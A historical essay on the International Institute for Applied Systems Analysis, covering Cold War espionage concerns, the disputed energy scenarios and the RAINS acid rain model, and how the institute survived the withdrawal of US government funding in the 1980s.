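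Some of the record still seems to be closed. In 2011, reviewers apparently withheld a two-page memorandum from February 1986 about congressional funding for IIASA. It appears on a list of papers removed from another folder, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Matlock Chron March 1986 (1/8)*. Nobody has shown from the public record that the Soviets gained anything important through the institute. The tapes of Belozerov, if he was Haugan's contact, are the best evidence that they misused it at all.

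The ban on secrets probably limited the damage from spying, and it let Raiffa ignore suspected intelligence officers whom the head of a weapons laboratory would have had to remove. But it did not help the institute answer accusations. IIASA had no secrets, so it could not check whether any were missing, as other laboratories could. Its critics pointed instead to what Soviet staff might be doing at a terminal or elsewhere in Vienna, and the institute could hardly prove that they were doing nothing wrong. Belozerov resigned over a report that he said was false. The following year, the Reagan administration added national security to its reasons for ending American support.

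## What the research achieved: energy, acid rain and climate

The Reagan administration had attacked the quality of IIASA's research before it cited national security concerns. McDonald reports that in 1981 the National Science Foundation gave poor quality as one of three reasons for ending its payments. The charge is hard to judge for the whole institute, which worked on subjects ranging from rivers to health care, but two large projects are documented well enough to examine closely. One was a study of the world's energy supply up to 2030, which one of IIASA's own researchers later criticized in detail. The other was RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that European governments used in treaty negotiations.

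Some of the smaller projects also did well. McDonald counts Holling's work on the spruce budworm, a forest pest, among the early successes. The insect does most of its damage in mature forest, so spraying that saves old trees also preserves its food, and foresters may have to keep spraying for decades. The pest was a North American problem, so nobody in Moscow had any reason to object to the results.

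### Energy for eight billion people

Wolf Häfele and his team wanted to know how the world could move from oil, gas and coal to sources that would not run out. They chose the fifty years from 1980 to 2030 because refineries and power plants last 25 to 30 years, so there would be time to replace them all twice. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part between 1973 and 1980. *Energy in a Finite World* (McDonald, 1981) summarised the results for general readers.

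The team measured energy use in terawatts, or trillions of watts. *On Energy and Economic Development* (Sassin, 1980) used kilowatts per person, which are easier to picture: one kilowatt used continuously is equivalent to about a metric ton of coal a year. In 1975 the world's four billion people used about two kilowatts each. Americans averaged 11, Europeans five, and people in the poorer countries less than one.

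The team divided the world into seven regions with similar resources and economies. North America was one, and the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were another. For each region the researchers worked through three linked computer models:

1. They began with assumptions about population, economic growth, habits and technical efficiency. From these a model called MEDEE-2 calculated how much energy people would need up to 2030.
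2. They converted the result into demand for electricity, liquid fuels and so on, and passed it to a second model, MESSAGE. It searched for the cheapest way to meet the demand, within limits on how fast a region could mine coal, import oil or build reactors.
3. A third model, IMPACT, calculated how much capital, labour, land and water the new mines and power plants would take. If the answer looked inconsistent with the original assumptions, the researchers changed them and started again.

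The models came from both sides of the Cold War. French scientists had developed the original MEDEE, and MESSAGE descended from a model by Häfele and the American Alan Manne. Yuri Kononov, a Soviet researcher, co-wrote the institute's report on IMPACT.

The team published two main scenarios, one with fairly high economic growth and one with lower growth. Both assumed the world's population would double to about eight billion.

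| | 1975 | Low scenario, 2030 | High scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use (terawatts) | 8.2 | 22.4 | 35.7 |
| Energy use per person (kilowatts) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Oil use (terawatts) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Oil's share of all energy | 47% | 22% | 19% |

The researchers had expected the world to find a way out of fossil fuels within the fifty years, but they found only a move to dirtier ones, such as tar sands, oil shale and heavy crude. Cars, aircraft and chemical plants would need more liquid fuel than the world's oil could supply, so in both scenarios the world turned more than half of the coal it mined in 2030 into liquid fuel. There was enough coal and uranium in the ground, but too little time to replace the machines that ran on oil. Even in the high scenario, the average Latin American in 2030 would use slightly less energy than the average Soviet or East European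 had used in 1975.

McDonald acknowledged in his summary that the scenarios assumed that there would be no catastrophic wars or miraculous inventions, and that countries would trade fuel freely and cooperate to a degree he called optimistic. He also stressed that the scenarios were not predictions.

### What Keepin found with a pocket calculator

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models, and what he found troubled him enough that he dropped his own project to investigate. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, put the cost of the whole programme at $6.5 million and the labour at 225 person-years. The cost was about twice the yearly budget that the founders had planned for the entire institute. He thought the project's size gave its conclusions more authority than the calculations behind them justified.

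Keepin tested the models by trying to reproduce their results without running them. For example, he looked up the oil data the team had entered into MESSAGE for the region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. The data specified a fixed amount of each of three grades of oil, at about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel, and set limits on how much the region could pump in any year and how much it could import. Keepin assumed that the region would pump the cheapest grade as fast as the limit allowed until it was gone, then start on the next, and import all it could. He drew the resulting curves on paper, and MESSAGE's results fell almost exactly on them.

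Gas, coal and uranium gave the same result in the high scenario, and so did nearly all the primary fuels in the low one. He concluded that the models were largely superfluous because the team's input assumptions already contained the answers. Keepin (1984) repeated in a journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, that several of the principal results had passed through the models unchanged. He and Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science with whom he had discussed the work at length, also published the criticism together that year.

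Keepin's other main objection was that tiny changes in the assumptions could overturn the results. This is because MESSAGE chose between technologies by minimising cost. Suppose electricity costs 100 a unit from reactors and 102 from coal plants. A model that only minimises cost will select as much reactor electricity as it can, but if that electricity turns out to cost 103, the model will switch to coal. That is a change of three percent, and nobody in 1980 could have known the price of a reactor in 2005 that accurately.

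He found this problem with the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. Breeders supplied a large share of the electricity in the scenarios because the team had assumed they would have a two percent cost advantage, starting about 25 years in the future. According to Keepin, early tests at IIASA had shown that such results were fragile, but the final reports did not cite those tests. Yet one of the study's widely publicised conclusions implied that the world should build a nuclear power plant every few days for fifty years.

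Keepin took the team's figures for energy demand as given and criticised only the supply side. He said he had no position on nuclear power. He praised the team for collecting consistent data on every part of the world. He also noted that many of the 140 scientists had nothing to do with the scenarios and that some strongly disagreed with the methods.

### Häfele's reply

Häfele and Rogner (1984) replied to Keepin in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? A Rebuttal*, which reused his title. They accused him of a "colossal" misunderstanding of what the models were for. They argued that physicists use models to predict and economists use them to project trends a few years ahead, but IIASA had used its models to keep each of several possible futures internally consistent so that, for example, no region imported coal that no other region had mined.

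Häfele and Rogner also thought it unfair to call the results trivial. In this kind of model, the cheapest solution always runs along some of the limits, and it is easy to trace once those limits are known. They argued that the hard part was finding realistic limits. To set the coal ceiling for Keepin's region, the team had consulted coal experts about Western Europe, kept Australian and South African coal separate, and estimated how much the ports could handle. Keepin could draw his curves quickly because others had already done this work. Häfele and Rogner added that they had never claimed to have a fully automatic loop of models, and that they considered using judgement between the steps a virtue.

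This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of what Keepin said. If the study's value lay in the experts' estimates, readers needed to see and debate those estimates. A diagram of linked computer models drew attention away from them.

Häfele and Rogner did find a real mistake by Keepin. He had claimed that nuclear power would disappear from North America by 2030 in the low scenario if it cost 16 percent more and the region could mine seven percent more coal. The seven percent applied only to the fifty-year total. For 2030, Keepin had raised the yearly limit on coal mining from 2,000 to 2,788 gigawatt-years, an increase of almost 40 percent.

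Häfele and Rogner then ran MESSAGE again with the changes as Keepin had described them. Some nuclear power remained, but it fell from 491 gigawatts to 160, and breeders fell from 301 to 37. A 16 percent error in a cost estimate for fifty years ahead, combined with slightly more coal, was enough to remove two-thirds of the region's nuclear electricity. They presented this as a refutation, but it supports Keepin's general point better than his own example did.

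Their reply ended with what they saw as the real reason for the quarrel, an old dispute over whether the world should live with little energy or build large plants to supply a lot. They refused to tell the poorest countries to make do with 0.6 kilowatts per person. They considered an average of three to four kilowatts reasonable, which for eight billion people comes to 24 to 32 terawatts, well inside the range of the two scenarios. This calculation needs no computer, which suggests that the totals depended heavily on a judgement about what people would need and deserve. The models were more useful for details such as the shortage of liquid fuel.

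### How the scenarios turned out

Leo Schrattenholzer (1992), who had been on Häfele's team, compared the scenarios with what had happened by 1990 and with newer forecasts for later years in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*. He found that the low scenario had come closest to the world's actual energy use, and that its total for 2020 was well within the range of forecasts made in 1992. The high scenario was much too high. He also recalled that the scenarios' designers had wanted actual demand to have an even chance of falling between the two. That is hard to reconcile with Häfele's claim that they were not forecasting.

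The worst error was in nuclear power. Even the low scenario had at least three times as much nuclear power in 2020 as the middle forecast made in 1992. The team had chosen most of its assumptions between 1976 and 1979, largely before the accident at Three Mile Island and well before Chernobyl. But it had also ignored a warning from other researchers in the programme, who had fitted curves to the way coal replaced wood and oil replaced coal. Their work suggested that nuclear power was growing faster than any earlier source had. The low scenario also had too little natural gas, so its total was good partly because the errors cancelled out.

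The argument did not divide East from West, and to its credit, IIASA published both Keepin's attack and Häfele's reply as its own working papers. But involving scientists from 20 countries had not protected the study from weak assumptions, and it probably made outsiders more willing to believe the results. Forecasts of AI risk from a joint American and Chinese institute might easily get the same undeserved trust.

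### Acid rain and a flat 30 percent

The acid rain project dealt with a narrower question that governments were already negotiating about. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Wind can carry these pollutants across several borders before they come down and acidify lakes and soils, so a country may be unable to save its forests by cleaning up only its own power plants.

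In 1979 governments from both blocs adopted a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. In 1985 a group of them agreed to reduce their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30 percent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did this without an integrated model. A flat percentage is easy to understand and looks fair, but it ignores where the sulphur lands and how much it costs to remove.

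IIASA began its Acid Rain Project in 1983 and spent six years on the model. The name RAINS stands for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation. Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk (1991), in *Science and Strategies in Europe*, explain how it works:

- **Emissions.** For each of 27 countries, the model estimates sulphur emissions from the fuel that power plants, factories and other users burn, the sulphur in that fuel, and the part of it that stays in the ash. It also estimates what each country would have to pay for cleaner fuel or for filters.
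- **Transport.** A table gives the share of each country's emissions that comes down in each part of Europe, in squares 150 kilometres wide. The table came from EMEP, a European monitoring programme under the United Nations, and takes account of wind and rain.
- **Damage.** The model estimates the effects on forest soils, on trees, and on lakes in Finland, Norway and Sweden. Soil can neutralise a certain amount of acid, but only at a certain speed, so damage may appear decades after the pollution begins.

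A user can enter a policy and see how it would affect the lakes and forests, or set a limit on the damage and have the model search for the cheapest emission cuts that would meet it.

### The deposition formula

The amount of sulphur that lands in a place is the sum of what arrives from every country:

D = (t₁ × E₁) + (t₂ × E₂) + … + (tₙ × Eₙ)

Here D is the deposition, E₁ is what the first country emits, and t₁ is the share of it that reaches the place. The model computes the set of emission cuts with the lowest total cost that keeps D at or below the chosen limit.

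Suppose only two countries, A and B, affect a lake, and each emits 100 units of sulphur. The lake receives 20 percent of A's emissions and 10 percent of B's, a total of 30 units, but it can tolerate only 25. Removing a unit of emissions costs 3 in A and 1 in B.

If B makes all the cuts, it must remove 50 units to keep five out of the lake, which costs 50. If A makes them all, it needs to remove only 25 units, but this costs 75. If both cut by the same amount, each removes about 16.7 units, and together they pay about 67. The cheapest plan therefore requires no cuts from A, even though A does more harm to the lake. Cutting in A would become the cheaper option if 40 percent of its emissions reached the lake, because each unit of sulphur kept out would then cost 7.5 in A and 10 in B.

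B may well object, since with equal cuts it would pay only 16.7 and A would pay 50. But A could pay B 40 to do all the cutting. B's net cost would then be 10 and A's would be 40, so both would pay less than with equal cuts. The model can show that such a bargain exists, but the governments still have to agree to it.

The real savings looked even larger. Alcamo and colleagues calculated what it would take to stop forest soils in Central Europe from becoming more acidic. They defined the region as Austria and West Germany in the West, and Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland in the East. The options in the second and third rows of this table would both achieve the goal.

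| Plan | Cut in Europe's sulphur dioxide from 1980 | Yearly cost (billion German marks) |
|---|---|---|
| What governments had already promised | 18% | 12 |
| Cheapest cuts that protect Central Europe's soils | 23% | 15.4 |
| The same percentage cut everywhere | about 70% | 52 |
| Best available technology everywhere | 82% | 83 |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the cheapest plan, because it leaves out the lakes and forests outside Central Europe that a 70 percent cut everywhere would also have helped. Still, the existing promises were clearly poor value. Under them, the share of Central European forest soils that were dangerously acid would rise from 5 percent in 1980 to 45 percent in 2040. If the governments had put the same 12 billion marks into a common fund and spent it where it did the most good, they could have removed another three million tonnes of sulphur dioxide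 a year.

### Why both blocs accepted RAINS

The sulphur table came from a monitoring programme set up in 1977 by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which also supplied the energy statistics. Both blocs belonged to the commission, so neither had to accept the other's figures. The remaining data also came from both sides. IIASA's researchers based their estimates of tree damage on a dying forest in the mountains of Czechoslovakia and took much of their cost data from West German power plants.

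Officials could also run the model themselves. The researchers built it in stages, in consultation with its intended users, and a government that disliked the energy forecast for its country could enter its own. Alcamo and colleagues end their list of findings by inviting anyone who doubts the findings to try the model. Agencies in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden tried it. Finland and Hungary used it as the starting point for their own models, and East Germany built parts of it into its national model.

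The East German case is particularly good evidence because nobody could have made East Germany use a model it distrusted. Poland went further. Its Institute for Meteorology and Water Management was a major partner in the project. In July 1989, while Poland still belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Polish and Dutch environment ministers jointly wrote that RAINS was a credible tool. A task force of the air pollution convention recommended that all member countries use it.

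Some suspicion would have been natural, because government bodies in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands helped pay for the work. Scandinavian lakes were among the first known to be damaged by acid rain, so two of these countries had an interest in making others cut emissions. Any government could open the model and look for bias, which probably helped. But most of the people who describe this trust built or supported the model, and there may have been sceptics who left less of a record.

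RAINS shared a weakness with the energy models, because its results also depended on the assumptions people entered. UNECE (1998), the UN commission in charge of the convention, noted that the model was based on national energy projections. A government could therefore try to influence the results by exaggerating how much coal it would burn. But RAINS was easier to check than the energy models, since nobody in 1981 could check a forecast of how many breeder reactors there would be in 2030. Other governments could challenge a coal projection, and monitoring stations could show within a year or so whether the sulphur was landing where RAINS predicted.

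### The sulphur protocol of 1994

By the early 1990s governments planned to follow the flat 30 percent cut with a protocol based on critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. A lake on granite has a much lower critical load than a lake on limestone, because limestone neutralises acid. In June 1992 a task force discussed 11 RAINS scenarios that IIASA had prepared for the new protocol. The scenarios compared what countries already planned with the cheapest ways of meeting targets based on critical loads.

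The negotiators also used the RAINS model to search for the cheapest emission cuts, according to IIASA (2021). The governments signed the protocol in Oslo in 1994. It set different targets for different countries, an approach the RAINS results had supported. IIASA writes that the negotiators took as their guiding rationale its method of dividing up the cuts by cost-effectiveness. Elsewhere it calls RAINS the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement.

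IIASA is praising its own work here, but the task force's papers and the design of the protocol support the main claim. The model's effect on air quality is much harder to determine, because communist rule had ended in Eastern Europe and analysts already expected economic restructuring there to reduce sulphur emissions considerably.

The protocol came roughly five years after the Cold War in Europe had ended, so it does not show that rival blocs would have let a joint institute guide a treaty between them. Before 1989, the scientists and officials built the model, agreed on the data and got used to working with it. When the politics became easier, the negotiators had a tool that both sides already knew. They kept using it, and for a 1999 protocol covering four pollutants, including ammonia from farms, they made IIASA the convention's official centre for this kind of modelling.

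### The climate workshop of 1978

IIASA also claims that a 1978 workshop on carbon dioxide, climate and society helped prepare the way for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The claim has some basis, since the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme co-sponsored the workshop and founded the IPCC ten years later. The Environment Programme also helped fund Häfele's energy study, on which British and American climate research centres cooperated. Rindzevičiūtė writes that IIASA hosted many pioneering studies of climate change.

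But several larger meetings came between the workshop and the IPCC, including the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1979 and a conference in Villach, Austria, in 1985. The workshop was one of many steps toward the panel, which would very probably exist without it.

In IIASA's energy study, Häfele's team examined whether waste heat from power plants could disturb the climate. They concluded that it was not a global problem, but that carbon dioxide was probably a serious long-term threat. They calculated their scenarios' carbon dioxide emissions separately, and Keepin complained that the models contained no explicit environmental limits. MESSAGE could therefore produce a scenario with a huge increase in coal without counting the damage to the climate as a cost.

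### Was the charge of poor research fair?

By 1981 the energy study already had expert critics. Keepin mentions two who published that year: Amory Lovins, who questioned its basic assumptions, and Dennis Meadows, who examined the models. Britain's Royal Society also had doubts about the institute's work. Others therefore shared the National Science Foundation's opinion, and Keepin's findings two years later gave it some support.

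The foundation had another reason to look for faults. The Reagan administration had proposed halving the budget of the division that paid for IIASA, so the division had to drop something. McDonald reports that several hundred American scientists wrote to the foundation's director and to members of Congress about the decision. Congress rejected the charge of poor quality in two successive years. It had no obvious motive to defend a research institute in Austria, though politicians are not the best judges of technical work such as linear programming.

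The heads of the World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme worried about the quality of research in the politicised UN system. McDonald writes that they were interested in giving contracts to IIASA because its staff were better and less political. Outside reviewers consistently praised IIASA's summer programme for young scientists.

The energy study deserved much of the criticism it got, at least for its scenarios, but it was only one part of the institute's work. RAINS is much stronger evidence of the quality of that work. It could not have influenced the American government's decision to stop paying, because IIASA started the project only in 1983, after the payments had ended.

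## How IIASA survived the loss of American government support

The American government stopped paying IIASA's dues at the end of 1982 and did not pay in full again for about ten years. The Charter's voting rule did not protect the institute against this.

### The reasons Washington gave

The crisis began in 1981, when the international division of the National Science Foundation faced losing half its budget and decided to stop funding IIASA. The foundation's director, John Slaughter, supported the decision. The division preferred other programmes, especially direct ones between two countries. It also complained that the Soviets gave too little in return and that the research was poor. Handler, still president of the National Academy of Sciences, protested to Slaughter, the White House budget director and the Secretary of State. Several Western European governments objected too, and Congress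 restored the money for 1982.

The administration removed IIASA's funding again in the next budget and added national security to its reasons. McDonald reports that Congress again disagreed about priorities, reciprocity and quality, but left security to the president. On 20 March 1982 Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, told the National Academy of Sciences that the withdrawal was complete. He repeated the complaints about reciprocity and Soviet abuse, and wrote that staying in would be particularly inappropriate while Washington was protesting against martial law in Poland. He suggested that the Academy give IIASA notice soon.

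Reagan signed a letter to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, on the same day, and it explains the complaint about reciprocity better than Keyworth did. Reagan wrote that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans had used IIASA to gain access to Western scientists, techniques and data banks beyond what Washington would normally have approved in a direct exchange, and had provided nothing comparable. He also mentioned the recent espionage case, meaning Belozerov's. The letter is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* folder.

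The foundation dropped IIASA months before the Polish government declared martial law, so martial law cannot explain the original decision. The alleged poor quality of IIASA's research is also a doubtful motive. The foundation had commissioned several outside reviews in the late 1970s and in 1980. The reviewers found weak projects as well as good ones, but according to McDonald every review led to further support.

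The complaint about reciprocity had more merit, since Moscow had often sent weak scientists. But Johnson's advisers had accepted an unequal exchange in the hope that contact would change the Soviet system. Reagan's officials doubted that it would, so the same exchange looked to them like a gift to an enemy. The American embassy in Vienna later wrote that enthusiasm for IIASA had faded as disillusionment with détente grew. That disillusionment probably explains the loss of American support better than any single official reason.

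### A new American member

IIASA's American member was an academy rather than the government, so US membership did not automatically end when the government stopped paying. In December 1981, before Keyworth's letter, supporters of the institute had formed a planning group. Charles Maechling, the lawyer who had helped Handler negotiate the institute's founding, chaired the group, and Chester Cooper of Oak Ridge Associated Universities ran it. Raiffa, Levien and the staff director of the House subcommittee on science also joined. The group worked closely with Holling, the Canadian ecologist who had just become IIASA's Director.

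At first the group tried to reverse the government's decision. Keyworth's letter ended that hope, and the National Academy of Sciences told IIASA that it would leave at the end of 1982. The group then looked for another American body to take the seat and for private money to pay the dues. The Academy and the administration promised that they would neither help nor obstruct this effort.

IIASA's Council gave the Americans time. It held an emergency meeting in April 1982 to reaffirm its support for the institute, and in June it heard Maechling and Cooper explain their plans. Raiffa meanwhile approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose council voted that summer to take on the membership. The two academies and IIASA passed matching resolutions, and the American Academy became the member on 1 January 1983. Harvey Brooks of Harvard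 chaired its committee for IIASA.

American scientists could not have used a private academy to take over their country's seat in an organisation of governments such as UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and, as Garfield recalled in *Let's Stand Up for Global Science*, took a quarter of the budget with it.

Agreements between Washington and Moscow were vulnerable too, because each survived only if the administration wanted it. A government paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library notes that Washington let its agreements with the Soviets on space, energy, and science and technology lapse in 1982. It later renewed others on atomic energy and housing, so official cooperation did not stop altogether.

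### Paying 57 percent of the dues

The American Academy now had to find about $2 million a year. Soviet dues for 1982 had been $1.92 million, and the Council increased the rate by 6 percent for 1983 to cover Austrian inflation, so each superpower owed about $2.04 million. The American Academy raised $1.15 million, or 57 percent of the American dues. The Soviets paid $1.92 million again, which was 94 percent of the new rate.

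Each smaller member's dues were 15 percent of a superpower's, according to an April 1985 IIASA briefing paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Science/Space, etc* folder. At that rate, full dues for 1983 from all 17 members, including Britain, would have come to about $8.6 million.

| | Due for 1983 | Paid | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.04 million | $1.15 million | $0.89 million |
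| Soviet Union | $2.04 million | $1.92 million | $0.12 million |
| Britain, which had left | $0.31 million | nothing | $0.31 million |

If the other members paid in full, the institute lost about 15 percent of its dues. Without the American Academy's money, it would have lost 28 percent, or about half if the Soviets had also stopped paying.

IIASA's finances worsened in 1984. According to the briefing paper, the Council cut each superpower's annual dues from 36 million Austrian schillings to 26 million, and the Americans paid only half of the lower amount, 13 million. The institute spent 140 million schillings that year and had to draw on its reserves.

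Accounts of the Soviet payments differ slightly. The paper states that Moscow had agreed to match the American contribution from 1984, while McDonald writes that Moscow kept paying its full 1982 amount and ignored the yearly increases. The Council may have kept an official rate but accepted less in practice. In any case, the Soviets were still paying more than the Americans in 1985.

The American money came mainly from large private foundations, including MacArthur and Sloan, and from companies that already supported IIASA's work for industry. According to the briefing paper, this money was hard to raise because the research was long-range and anyone could read the results.

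### The Soviet Union nearly leaves

The Soviet Union nearly left IIASA in 1982. Kosygin, who had protected the project since his meeting with Johnson, had died in 1980, and Soviet officials could reasonably ask why they should pay when the American government would not. McDonald writes that senior Soviet officials had already decided to withdraw. Gvishiani then gathered Communist Party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk, who chaired the State Committee for Science and Technology. Marchuk hesitated, but they persuaded him, and he then won over Yuri Andropov, the longtime head of the KGB, who became the Soviet leader that November.

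McDonald cites no document for this story, and he interviewed Gvishiani, its hero, so the details may be embellished. Andropov's part also fits two opposite views of the institute. He may have listened to Marchuk's scientific arguments, or he may have thought IIASA was useful to his former agency. Nobody has published evidence that settles this.

The American embassy's cable of April 1986, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, suggests more ordinary reasons for Soviet loyalty. IIASA's staff told the diplomats that a posting to Laxenburg was a powerful incentive for the managers of Soviet research. Gvishiani had reportedly tried to keep the postings for his own institute, but others had pressed for a share, and almost half of the Soviet researchers now came from outside it. The embassy suspected that enough people in Soviet science had a stake in IIASA to sustain support even without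 Gvishiani. His position was in no immediate danger, since he had become deputy chairman of Gosplan, the state planning committee, under Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Britain and France

The Royal Society announced in May 1982 that it would withdraw from IIASA. It cited the American government's decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, though it later took back the second reason. Another British body, the Fellowship of Engineering, agreed to replace it if someone provided the money, but nobody did, and British membership ended.

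Donella Meadows (1987), a co-author of *The Limits to Growth* who had worked with scientists at IIASA, wrote in a newspaper column that Reagan had persuaded Margaret Thatcher to pull Britain out of the institute. She gave no source. The Royal Society had complained about IIASA for years and may not have needed much persuading. But its complaints do not explain why the Fellowship of Engineering could not get money either, so political pressure may have played a part.

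France stayed, but its support declined unevenly for a decade. The Council voted unanimously to end French membership in 1993, after the American government had come back.

### Slow grants from Washington

The American government made its first concession in 1984. The American Academy asked it to renew its support, and Erwin Lanc, the Austrian foreign minister, raised the subject with George Shultz, the Secretary of State, when the Austrian president visited Washington. Shultz replied that the government had been right to stop paying, since private donors were now doing more. But he said his department would sympathetically consider, case by case, requests from American agencies to fund particular IIASA projects.

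Thomas Lee became Director that September and tried to make the institute easier to defend. He set up an advisory board under Don Kendall, the head of PepsiCo, with senior executives from companies such as Siemens, Fiat and Toshiba. He also wanted outside contracts to supply a quarter of the budget, up from 6 percent in 1984. The official figure for 1985 was 11 percent. Ayrault, the Council's secretary, told the embassy that the true figure had reached a quarter, and that the official one was lower because the institute had counted American project money as dues to help the American Academy meet its obligations.

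Keyworth had softened too. On 20 March 1985, exactly three years after telling the National Academy of Sciences to leave the institute, he wrote to Lee that "the concept of IIASA is a good one".

Congress then put $500,000 for IIASA, about a quarter of the American dues, into the National Science Foundation's budget for 1986. In October 1985 Lee asked the foundation for that amount a year for three years, to support work on six subjects, including acid rain, population ageing and methods for making decisions under uncertainty. He pointed out that a programme run by a council of sixteen members could not easily be divided into separate American projects. By January 1986 the foundation was ready to pay for the first year, although its draft award left out acid rain, the subject of the institute's best model.

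Shultz's rule required the State Department to review the grant, and in March the White House demanded that several agencies review it too. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, had recently raised the old security concerns. The White House memorandum said that the president had stopped the funding in 1982 because of hostile intelligence and poor reciprocity. It did not mention the budget, which had been the original problem.

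American intelligence agencies also assessed the proposal. According to a draft State Department letter summarising their findings, they feared that the Soviets would exploit access to advanced American technology and might use some of the modelling for military purposes. They also thought that, because of how the institute worked, it could not keep its Soviet staff away from such information. They noted only one possible gain for the United States, in theoretical mathematics, where the Soviets were strong. The State Department was still willing to let the grant go ahead if the foundation guarded against these abuses and the cooperation demonstrably benefited the United States.

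The refusal came in March 1987, almost a year and a half after Lee's request. Meadows blamed John Poindexter, the national security adviser, for holding up the proposal for nearly a year before he lost his job in the Iran-Contra affair. She concluded that the refusal must have been ideological because the White House gave no security reasons. The papers from 1986 make that less certain, since the intelligence agencies and Weinberger had objected on security grounds, whether or not anyone repeated those objections in public.

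Later requests did better. McDonald lists grants of $455,000 for the 1987 budget year, $550,000 for 1988 and $845,000 for 1989, a total of $1.85 million, which was slightly less than the Soviets paid in a single year. One award, described on Grantome, a database of research grants, covered four of the six subjects in Lee's 1985 proposal and replaced the other two, acid rain and environmental monitoring, with computer-controlled manufacturing and the effects of climate change. The addition of manufacturing suggests that the main worry may not have been that the Soviets would learn something useful.

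Each proposal also took 14 to 15 months to get through security clearance and scientific review. The award listed on Grantome funded only one year, so a project's review could last longer than its funding.

In 1987, at the urging of Michael Kirby, a Canadian senator, the Council changed the official dues to match what members were actually paying. The Americans were by then paying about half of what they owed, and most Eastern European members had reduced their hard-currency payments in proportion. Other members were envious because they also wanted to pay less and choose their favourite projects.

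### The White House returns

By early 1989 the American Academy had lost patience. Its committee asked George Bush's new administration for a high-level review, and resolved to give IIASA notice if the government did not restore full dues by the end of the year. In May Brooks wrote to James Baker, the new Secretary of State, and in August Baker's deputy, Lawrence Eagleburger, replied that nothing had changed.

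The committee kept lobbying the State Department, the White House and Congress, and by the end of October the National Security Council was leading a new review. In late November officials from several agencies agreed that the government no longer had any security reason to stay out of IIASA. On 28 December Allan Bromley, Bush's science adviser, telephoned Brooks to say that the president was determined to take part.

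Climate policy had given the White House its own reason to take an interest in IIASA. At a conference in the Dutch town of Noordwijk that November, most of the more than 60 countries present supported targets and timetables for cutting greenhouse gases. The United States refused, saying nobody knew enough about how to make the cuts or what they would cost. Bromley reported to Bush that no international body could supply good answers, and Bush told him to create one. The administration planned three regional research centres, and from the start it seriously considered using IIASA as the one for Europe and Africa.

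McDonald credits this plan, the lobbying and the decline in security fears. The lobbying alone had not been enough, since Eagleburger turned the committee down in August. Between then and December, the Berlin Wall fell, communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe, and Bush drew criticism over Noordwijk. Still, the committee's deadline probably forced officials to reconsider the institute when their old objections were weakest.

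The American government resumed funding slowly and with conditions. It would not pay ordinary dues, but it would support a research programme on the global environment and on the Eastern economies that were leaving central planning. According to an award text on Grantome, Bush decided to redirect IIASA's research towards American concerns. According to another, the State Department was still certifying in April 1990 that a grant for five named projects agreed with foreign policy.

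By May 1990, Brooks had enough assurance to promise that the American Academy would stay. Peter de Janosi, who had coordinated the lobbying, became IIASA's Director in August and began negotiating a new research plan, which the Council adopted in 1991. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992. The American Academy continued to sponsor the American committee until the National Academies took back the membership in 2003.

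### Why the institute survived

IIASA's nongovernmental form allowed the United States to replace one scientific body with another as its member, but the new member still needed funding. Britain had the same right and a willing replacement, but its membership lapsed because nobody would pay. The United States had rich private foundations whose programmes suited IIASA's work, and McDonald considers them critical. He notes that no other member organisation in the institute's history managed to replace a complete loss of government money.

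Even so, the foundations could not have rescued the institute alone. They never covered the full American dues, and there would have been little reason for an East-West institute without Moscow. The Soviet Union's willingness to accept a lower American contribution therefore mattered at least as much as the foundations' money. Accepting less was easier for Moscow because it kept control of the chair and its scientists kept their places in Laxenburg. It also kept Western scientists at the institute whom Moscow could not have replaced with its own.

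The smaller members provided roughly half of the dues, so an American default could not bankrupt the institute at once. They also kept pressing Washington. Kreisky wrote to Reagan and Lanc lobbied Shultz, and the embassy thought the 1984 concession was meant more for the Austrians than for IIASA. If the institute had had only two members, each would have had to decide in 1982 whether to support all of it or close it. But having many members also meant that others could follow the United States in leaving or paying less. The Royal Society cited the American withdrawal when it left, and the Eastern Europeans used the American shortfall as a reason to reduce their payments.

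The importance of individuals is harder to judge. Raiffa found the new American member, Maechling and Cooper persuaded the Council to wait, and Gvishiani apparently reversed a decision in Moscow. All of them except Cooper had helped to create the institute, and they knew whom to approach. McDonald, who used Maechling's own files, may give the rescuers too much credit. But somebody had to ask the American Academy to take over the seat, and the National Academy of Sciences had promised only to stay neutral.

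### A smaller and more cautious institute

IIASA arguably survived by becoming weaker. It used up reserves, lost Britain as a member and accepted lower dues, first in practice and then in its official rates. The Director spent much of his time looking for contracts, some of which had little to do with systems analysis. American officials gained influence over the research as they paid less for it, because they could approve individual projects instead of contributing to a programme the Council had chosen.

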